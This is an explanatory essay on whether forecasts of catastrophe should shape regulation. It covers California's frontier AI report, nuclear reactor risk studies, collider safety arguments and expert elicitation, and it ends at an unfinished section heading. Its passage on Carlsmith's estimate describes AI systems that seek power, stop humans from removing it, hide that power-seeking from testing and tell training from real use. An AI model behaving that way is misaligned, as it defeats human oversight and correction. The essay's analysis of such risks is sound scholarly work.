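# Should predictions of catastrophe guide the regulation of extreme technological risks?

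## What would it mean to let predictions of catastrophe guide regulation?

An extreme technological risk is the possibility that a technology will cause mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Severe-scenario analysts study the worst outcomes a technology could have, whether or not they think those outcomes are likely. Some do think them likely, and have issued warnings about nuclear power, particle accelerators, engineered viruses and, most prominently in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators have difficulty assessing such warnings because there are no past cases to count, and other experts often put the probability of the harm close to zero.

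*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by a California working group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), says that inaction on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is extremely harmful if "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks" are right. In the same sentence, the group says it is uncertain whether they will be. It isn't obvious how a government should act on such a conditional warning.

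### Where the sentence came from

The report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered only the most expensive AI models, with a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to be able to switch off the models they directly controlled, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

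Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he wanted any California rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he thought this bill lacked an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any implication that his bill had no empirical basis.

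On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help supply the analysis (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Li had criticised SB 1047 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*), and in Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* she explained why existential worries were not her priority. So at least one of the three who led the work was not predicting catastrophe. The group's recommendations later contributed to SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

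The group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. The draft had the same sentence, except that its subject was "those who speculate about the most extreme risks", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025).

The June wording is more flattering and more precise. "Speculate" suggests guesswork, which inclines readers to discount a prediction before they consider it, while "analysis" implies a method. The two phrases also cover different people. Someone can speculate about extreme risks and conclude that they are remote, and it's unclear what that person being "right" would have to do with the harm from inaction. The June wording covers only those whose work leads them to expect, or at least take seriously, the extreme outcome.

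The final report's section on feedback and revisions describes more than 60 submissions and lists the substantive changes chapter by chapter, but it doesn't mention this one. Two explanations for the change seem plausible, though both are guesses. The group added several paragraphs of new evidence on frontier AI risks between March and June, which may have made "speculate" look unfair. The report also counts modelling and theoretical prediction as evidence, so calling the people who do such work speculators was inconsistent with the rest of the text.

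Others in Sacramento still used the older vocabulary. In May 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a legislative hearing, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic or even existential, and asked how the Legislature should weigh them.

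### The argument, with its gaps

Written out as an argument for regulation, the California sentence looks something like this:

1. If the analysts are right, doing nothing now will be enormously costly.
2. The analysts may be right.
3. So the government should act now.

Bommasani and colleagues assert the first two but not the third, and they say they argue neither for nor against any particular law. Still, the sentence reads as a push towards acting because it closes a passage about policy windows, the periods when a government can easily shape a technology.

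The passage concerns the early internet, where researchers were calling for better network security by the 1970s but policymakers made no structural reforms. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the network went commercial, and by then fixing the foundations was no longer practical. This gives some support to the word "now" in the first premise, since some chances to fix a technology can be lost. It gives less support to the second premise, because anyone choosing the example today already knows that those warnings were correct.

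As stated, 3 doesn't follow from 1 and 2. It is equally true that if the people who dismiss the extreme risks are right, costly rules against those risks achieve nothing. Both conditionals can be true, and neither is enough to determine what a regulator should do. That may be part of why people in opposing camps welcomed the draft. SiliconANGLE reported favorable comments from both Wiener and Dean Ball, a researcher who had been glad to see SB 1047 vetoed.

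Three quantities are missing: how probable it is that the analysts are right, what action costs, and how much of the harm action would prevent. The standard way to combine them is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $100. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss which a rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. Without the rule the expected loss is *pL*. With the rule it is *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C*. The rule is worth having when

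*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The California sentence is about *L* and says only that it would be very large. Newsom's veto message, oddly enough, touches more of the formula. His complaint that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, is a claim that *r* was low. His worry about curtailing innovation concerns *C*. And the demand for a trajectory analysis amounts, roughly, to a demand for a better estimate of *p*. He could therefore accept that catastrophe was worth preventing and consistently reject the bill. (Whether he was correct about *r* and *C* is another matter.)

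Nothing guarantees that *r* is positive, either. A rule that drives developers to a jurisdiction with laxer oversight could raise the expected loss.

### What kind of probability?

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that doubles wheat yields. A few analysts who study severe scenarios warn that it could spread beyond farmland, mutate, and kill grasses of every kind, including wheat, rice and maize, causing much of humanity to starve. They estimate the probability at 2%. Most other biologists think the mechanism is barely possible and estimate one in a million.

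The worldwide failure of cereal crops is the worst-case scenario, meaning the most harmful outcome that anyone considers possible, regardless of how probable it is. Calling it a tail risk adds the claim that its probability is low, so an analyst who gave it a 60% chance would not be describing a tail risk. In public argument, critics sometimes mistake a description of a worst case for a forecast.

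In the strict sense, risk means that outcomes have known probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses the example of new drugs, which sometimes damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and trials can measure how often a given dose causes it. Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the outcomes but can't justify any probabilities for them. The bacterium seems to be a case of this, which would mean that the 2% can't be justified. Nobody has released such a bacterium before, and a trial on ten fenced fields would reveal little about a mutation that might need a million fields and twenty years to appear.

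The 2% and the one in a million are then both subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something will happen, and it need not come from data or a model. The biologists' figure may deserve more trust because it draws on more knowledge of bacteria, but it isn't a measurement.

Catastrophes from AI may be even harder to predict than one from the bacterium. Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, a condition they call radical uncertainty, borrowing the term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Analysts can assign probabilities only to events that someone has described. If nobody has thought of the worst event, it gets no probability, and a regulator who adds up the listed dangers will leave it out without noticing.

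### Three things "guided by" can mean

People who say that predictions of catastrophe should guide regulation may mean any of three policies, which lead to different rules for the bacterium.

**Adopting the analysts' probabilities.** The regulator puts the analysts' 2% into the formula. Suppose the crop failure is priced at $20 trillion, though it is debatable whether anyone can price mass death. Suppose also that a ban would prevent all of the loss and cost $100 billion in forgone harvests. The expected loss is 2% of $20 trillion, or $400 billion, so the regulator bans the bacterium. The decision depends on whose probability the regulator uses, because with the other biologists' figure the expected loss is $20 million, far less than the ban would cost.

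A regulator who wanted to treat AI this way could use existing estimates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that on current trajectories 18 of 24 AI risk domains carried at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the overall chance of a catastrophe also depends on how much these risks overlap. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% or higher. If the same few events would set off all of them, it could be as low as 10%. The regulator would have to choose between these assumptions or find experts willing to estimate the overlap.

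**A regulator could prepare for the scenario without believing it likely.** It would use the analysts' description of the catastrophe but not their estimate of its probability, and ask what everyone would wish they had done beforehand if the bacterium did escape. It would allow sales, but the company might have to make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient that wild soil lacks. The state might monitor field edges and keep a reserve of seed for crops that aren't grasses.

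The United States already does something similar with terrorism. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a question that the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program put to large insurers in its 2024 data call. In the scenario, a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal, explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, with a light wind from the southwest. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' medical claims. Because the date had already passed without such an attack, they could do this without believing it would happen. *Dark Speculation* proposes similar exercises for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would then estimate probabilities and losses, so that a scenario isn't judged likely just because it is vivid.

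Preparation still depends on probability, though, because it still costs money. Say the safeguards for the bacterium cost $2 billion and would prevent half of the loss:

| Rule | Cost | Expected loss avoided at 2% | Expected loss avoided at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $100 billion | $400 billion | $20 million |
| Safeguards | $2 billion | $200 billion | $10 million |

At a probability of one in a million, neither rule is worth its cost. The safeguards become worth their cost at one in 5,000 and remain the better choice until just under 1%, above which the ban is better. A regulator who chooses the safeguards therefore only needs a reason to think that the probability lies somewhere in that wide range, which is much easier to defend than an estimate of 2%. The safeguards still wouldn't satisfy everyone. By the analysts' own estimate, they leave half of the expected loss in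 place, and by the other biologists' estimate, they waste nearly all of the $2 billion.

**Giving the analysts a hearing** means that the regulator must invite their evidence, read it and answer it in public, but may then license the bacterium with no conditions. The California group gave its critics this kind of hearing when it summarised their criticisms of its draft, called them valuable, and said it disagreed with many of them. A hearing takes few resources, and some chance that the analysts know something the regulator doesn't is enough to justify it. How much it protects anyone depends on whether the regulator is open to changing course, which a procedure can't guarantee.

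Much of the disagreement about whether to "listen to" people who predict catastrophe comes from confusing these policies. When a critic objects to adopting made-up probabilities and a defender replies that the government should prepare for bad outcomes, both can be right.

### Acting too early and waiting too long

A regulator can make two kinds of error. A false alarm means acting against a danger that isn't real, as when the state bans a harmless bacterium and loses the harvests. A missed warning means failing to act against a real danger. In the invented case, a false alarm costs $100 billion and a missed warning $20 trillion, so a prediction that is very probably wrong can still justify a rule. But a missed warning costs only 200 times as much as a false alarm, so a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe can't justify a ban.

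The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, contains the best-known statement of the problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

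The risk of acting early, one half of the dilemma, includes more than false alarms. The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". A measure is unnecessary if the danger doesn't exist, but it can be ineffective even when the danger is real. If the state required a kilometre of bare ground around every field of treated wheat, but the bacterium travelled on windblown dust, the crops would still fail even though the analysts were right and the government acted on their warning. Farmers would have rearranged their land, inspectors would have learned to measure the gap, and the public would believe that someone had dealt with the danger.

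The dilemma is sharper when the regulator has chosen a policy that is hard to undo. A hearing is easy to reverse, safeguards are somewhat harder, and a ban can be very hard to undo once it has an enforcement agency and competitors who benefit from it. The danger of waiting depends on what form the evidence would take. Many harms begin with limited damage, which gives a warning while there is still time to respond, but the first conclusive evidence about the bacterium might be the loss of a harvest across a continent. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their account of the dilemma does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

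## How do analysts predict a catastrophe that has never happened?

The grass-killing bacterium and its 2% were fictional. Analysts who study a real danger usually start from what they can observe, such as smaller accidents or the failure rates of single parts, and reason from there to the event nobody has seen. Where they lack observations, they rely on judgment. Estimating the odds of losing control over advanced AI takes a great deal of judgment, far more than estimating the odds of an asteroid impact.

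### Extrapolating from smaller events

Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a worldwide famine, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones. They can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and extend that pattern to larger impacts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) explain that scientists can also calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere, using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics.

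Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts of a certain size happen once in ten years, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact 100,000 times as energetic is five such steps away, so it is 8⁵, or about 33,000, times rarer and happens once in roughly 330,000 years. If the true factor is six instead of eight, it happens once in about 78,000 years, because a modest error in the factor compounds with every step beyond the data.

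The method also assumes that the same process produces small and large events. This is reasonable for rocks moving under gravity but much less so for AI, because humans losing control of an AI system may not be a larger version of any recorded software failure.

### Fault trees and event trees

In the 1950s, nuclear engineers had too few reactors and accidents to extrapolate from. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts to estimate the probability. It settled on about one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and admitted that nobody knew, or would ever know, the exact figure.

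The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted a firmer number to reassure the public, as the historian Thomas Wellock recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1972 the AEC began a three-year project, costing about $4 million, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project produced the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January.

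Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Each path ends in an outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that outcome. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system, such as emergency cooling, and works back through its possible causes (a stuck valve, a power cut, an operator's mistake) until it reaches parts with known failure rates. From those rates, engineers can estimate how often the system will fail, even if it never has.

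Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. The core melts if the pipe breaks and both pumps fail. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But suppose one pump failure in twenty has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire in a shared cable duct. Both pumps then fail at least one time in 2,000, and a melt is at least five times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and analysts can easily leave it out of a tree.

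The team modelled each release of radioactivity in different weather and over different populations, 140,000 combinations in all. They put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. The most likely core melt would kill nobody. Accidents with 1,000 or more deaths had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that came to one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre. The worst accident they calculated would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion. They said the probabilities might be about five times too high or too low. They conceded that they couldn't prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an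 important one.

After complaints from Congress, especially about the executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which made accidents look rarer, but had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made accidents look more frequent. The group was sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It also pointed out that nobody can make such a tree mathematically complete, and was unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the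 study claimed.

In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed with him about the uncertainty. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed WASH-1400, more favourably. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, WASH-1400's figures were probably pessimistic, and if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) sided with Lewis. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, though it still supported the method.

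Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a severe accident. The President's Commission that investigated it judged that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. WASH-1400 had correctly identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and Wellock notes that Three Mile Island involved both. Lewis and colleagues had complained months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding. Most of the public argument about the study was about its totals.

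The accident is a weaker test of the totals. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the study's estimate for such a release consistent with the accident, but many other estimates would have been consistent too. The US industry had accumulated about 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years is about 2% if melts occur once in 20,000 reactor-years, and 18% if they occur once in 2,000. If the accident counts as a core melt (about half the core melted), someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible should afterwards have favoured the higher one by about nine to one, though on the evidence of a single accident.

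Engineers kept the method, and its calculations now play a major role in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decisions, alongside qualitative engineering judgment. According to Wellock, the calculations became more useful once nobody needed them to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

### A chain of conditional probabilities

An analyst without failure records can build something like an event tree by estimating the probability of each branch from judgment. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system whose objectives differ from what its designers intended may have a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it away. He contrasts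 this with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not act to prevent its removal.

He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having come true. The last two columns, which are not his, shift his first five estimates by ten percentage points and leave the sixth unchanged.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
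|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 30% | 50% |
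| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
| **Result** | | **about 5%** | **about 2%** | **about 12%** |

Carlsmith gave reasons for his doubts at most steps. Specialised programs might handle most tasks, in which case few people would want to build systems that plan (step 2). Ordinary testing might expose power-seeking before release, unless a system could hide it (step 3). A series of smaller accidents might frighten companies and governments into acting (step 4). Damage of $1 trillion, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control (step 5).

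Each ten-point change looks small, and few people could say why 40% was right for step 3 and 50% wrong, but together the changes alter the answer more than sixfold. When Carlsmith tried his own low-end and high-end values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he raised his overall figure to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the steps.

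The number of steps also affects the estimate. Someone who gives every step 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will arrive at 11% for a story with ten steps and about 1% for a story with twenty, whatever the story is about. There is no standard way to divide a story into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, but adds a separate claim about situational awareness: that some systems will know what they are and be able to tell training from real use. Using fewer steps can make the estimate too high, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen. Carlsmith checked his result with a three-step version and again got about 5%, but by then he was used to his earlier numbers.

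It is also hard to estimate a step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. By step 5, AI systems have already done enormous damage and the world has failed to prevent it, so a reader who pictures today's world at that step will probably set the probability too low. Carlsmith also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. But he had a general sense that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

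With a range of 1% to 40%, the 5% estimate is too uncertain to count for much in a cost-benefit calculation. The chain is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who put the total risk at 0.1% and 20% can compare their estimates for each step and may find that nearly all of the gap comes from step 3, which researchers can at least study.

### What nobody can rule out

Some analysts decline to give a probability and ask only whether an outcome is possible given what people know. The philosopher Gregor Betz, in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), shows that "possible" is itself ambiguous. If analysts call an outcome possible only after someone has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge, they will miss dangers that nobody has modelled yet. Calling every outcome possible until someone rules it out would include almost anything that people can describe. Betz recommends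 telling policymakers separately which outcomes scientists have shown to be possible, which they have ruled out, and which remain open. The bacterium would fall in the last group, because nobody has shown either that a microbe could kill every kind of grass or that none could.

Physicists did a real analysis of this kind for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, after critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered no probability. They tried to exclude the disaster with three successive arguments, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out:

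- Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once.
- Cosmic rays, the natural particles that constantly strike the Earth, make similar collisions. If black holes from those collisions are harmless but black holes from the collider are dangerous, then the black holes must be both stable and quick to lose their electric charge, and known physics suggests that this combination is impossible.
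- If known physics is wrong about that, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also form in dense stars struck by cosmic rays. They would destroy those stars much sooner than the ages astronomers observe. Any slower black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the planet.

A regulator can't commission work like this for every disaster that someone imagines. In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed ways to choose among them. He would first ask whether acting involves more uncertainty than not acting. In an example from Ord and colleagues, dropping a pencil might destroy the world by some unknown route, but so might not dropping it, so the two worries cancel. Releasing a new organism is different, because leaving it in the laboratory has no comparable set of unknown effects. Hansson would then give more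 attention to an unknown danger if the technology is new, if its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and if it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that people may be unable to restore.

The bacterium meets all these conditions. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions like the collider's for billions of years, which removes most of the worry about the collider's apparent novelty. Hansson's conditions help in deciding what to investigate, but they don't determine how much a regulator should spend on a danger that meets them all.

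### Asking experts for a number

The AEC's 1957 poll was an early, crude form of expert elicitation, in which organisers ask specialists for their subjective probabilities and combine the answers. Modern versions are more careful. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, participants spent months exchanging arguments and earned money for persuading each other. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise such estimates, consider it the best exercise of its kind up to 2024.

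The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

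Combining experts' estimates can hide their disagreement. If half a panel puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and the other half puts it at 0.01%, the average is about 5%, which nobody on the panel believes. A regulator learns more from the range of estimates, and even more from the experts' reasons for them.

### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

When an analysis concludes that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, what it supports is a conditional claim: the probability is one in a billion if the analysis is sound. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. The probability that a regulator needs is then

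P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original figure, and about 99.9% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

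Arguments may fail more often than the assumed one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. More sophisticated work fails too. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, calculating from its heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important lithium-7 reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

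In one case from particle physics, the safety argument itself was faulty. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that it would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential safety analysis put the probability of such a disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

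Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument had a gap, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They repaired the argument using the rate at which planets form, and arrived at a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

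Ord and colleagues rightly treat this as proof that experts can miss a serious flaw. But as far as anyone can tell, the flaw hid no danger, because the corrected limit was lower than the old one. This matters for the weakest number in their formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A physicist could fairly say that most mistakes in a safety paper don't make the collider dangerous. In the worked example, lowering that chance from one in 1,000 to one in a billion brings the total back to one in a billion.

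Ord and colleagues respond by reasoning backwards from the risk society would tolerate. If the limit for the LHC is 1,000 expected deaths, and the world has 6.5 billion people, as it did at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. It may well be that low, but Ord and colleagues wanted someone to argue for this instead of assuming it, and they thought the existing safety report should not be the final word.

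Extremely small probabilities should make a regulator suspicious. People who dismissed the fears about the LHC put the odds of a strangelet disaster at about 1 in 50 million, which the Oxford blog post *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* disputes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for black holes. Even a one in a trillion chance that the reasoning is wrong would be at least 10²⁸ times larger, so nobody should be as confident as that number implies. Several independent arguments help more than a smaller probability from a single argument, because a disaster would require all of them to fail, which is why the three arguments about black holes were valuable.

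Uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues may also be wrong about the formula. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are, and that one in a billion was right all along, weighting the two answers by their probabilities gives about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the original figure.

Correcting a high estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 5% and has an even chance of being flawed. If a flaw would mean there is no risk, the corrected estimate is 2.5%. If it would mean the risk is 10%, the corrected estimate is 7.5%. The formula is therefore a reason to avoid overconfidence, including among people who predict catastrophe, and gives their predictions no general support.

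### Are the numbers for AI only guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can use induction from a reference class, a set of similar past events, as car insurers do with accident records. The forecaster can also use deduction from a trustworthy model of how the world works. Without either, the forecaster can only offer a subjective probability and ask for trust.

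"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that AI catastrophe has no adequate reference class of past events. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The paper finds no adequate model either. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is far less reliable than the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, and it doesn't address loss of control. That leaves subjective probability, which the paper calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". It argues that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't make these estimates reliable, because forecasters' scores reveal almost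 nothing about their skill at judging very rare events.

Their argument is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by forbidding the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons, and it can't give reasons that the forecaster never had. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic activity, and they think governments can use forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

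They are right that no one can currently justify 3% over 0.3% to a sceptic. But the division into three routes is too sharp, because most serious estimates mix them. WASH-1400 combined records of pump failures with a model of the reactor and a good deal of judgment about people. Lewis and colleagues were willing to accept "credible subjective probabilities" in such a calculation where the technical expertise was good enough. The inputs to Carlsmith's chain are subjective, but a critic can challenge its logic step by step. AI estimates also mix the routes, with very little induction and a great deal of judgment. They are poor evidence, but better than an unexplained hunch.

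The argument is also weaker than it seems, because governments still have to judge the risk even if they refuse to put a number on it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so someone has to decide using whatever rough probabilities are available. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They don't put a number on that claim, but leaving the number out doesn't make the claim better supported.

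Numbers also have practical advantages over words. Two officials can both call a risk "very unlikely" when one means 5% and the other means one in a million, and they may not notice the difference. People who give a figure can also say in advance what would change it. One official might move from one in a million to one in 1,000 after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, while another would barely move from 10% because she already expects such an attack. They then know that they disagree about whether an attack is likely, which events may settle within a few years. Analysts also estimate the probability of other dangers with poor reference classes, such as a war turning nuclear, and a change in the estimates can be informative even when nobody trusts their level. These are reasons to state and track estimates, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate, so they give weaker support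 for putting the median into a cost-benefit formula.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked in the comments whether the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. That seems a fair requirement to add, and it leaves fewer suitable policies.

Another reader pointed out that even with more data, it would be unclear what the probability of an AI disaster "if nobody intervenes" means. AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell, and nobody can say which of that work counts as intervention. The same probability is clear for an asteroid, which will come regardless of what people do. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI. But a regulator could ask experts to estimate the probability of disaster with a particular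 rule in force and without it, since the value of the rule depends only on the difference. These estimates would still be subjective, and the difference between two uncertain numbers can be harder to judge than either number.

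## How accurate have these predictions been?

Forecasters who can't justify an estimate might still earn trust through a good record, but nobody can build a direct record of predicting human extinction. If humanity is alive in 2100, that will be almost as consistent with an extinction estimate of 3% as with one of 0.38%, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. Regulators can only check how well the same people, or people who reason like them, predicted smaller or nearer events.

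### The famines of the 1970s

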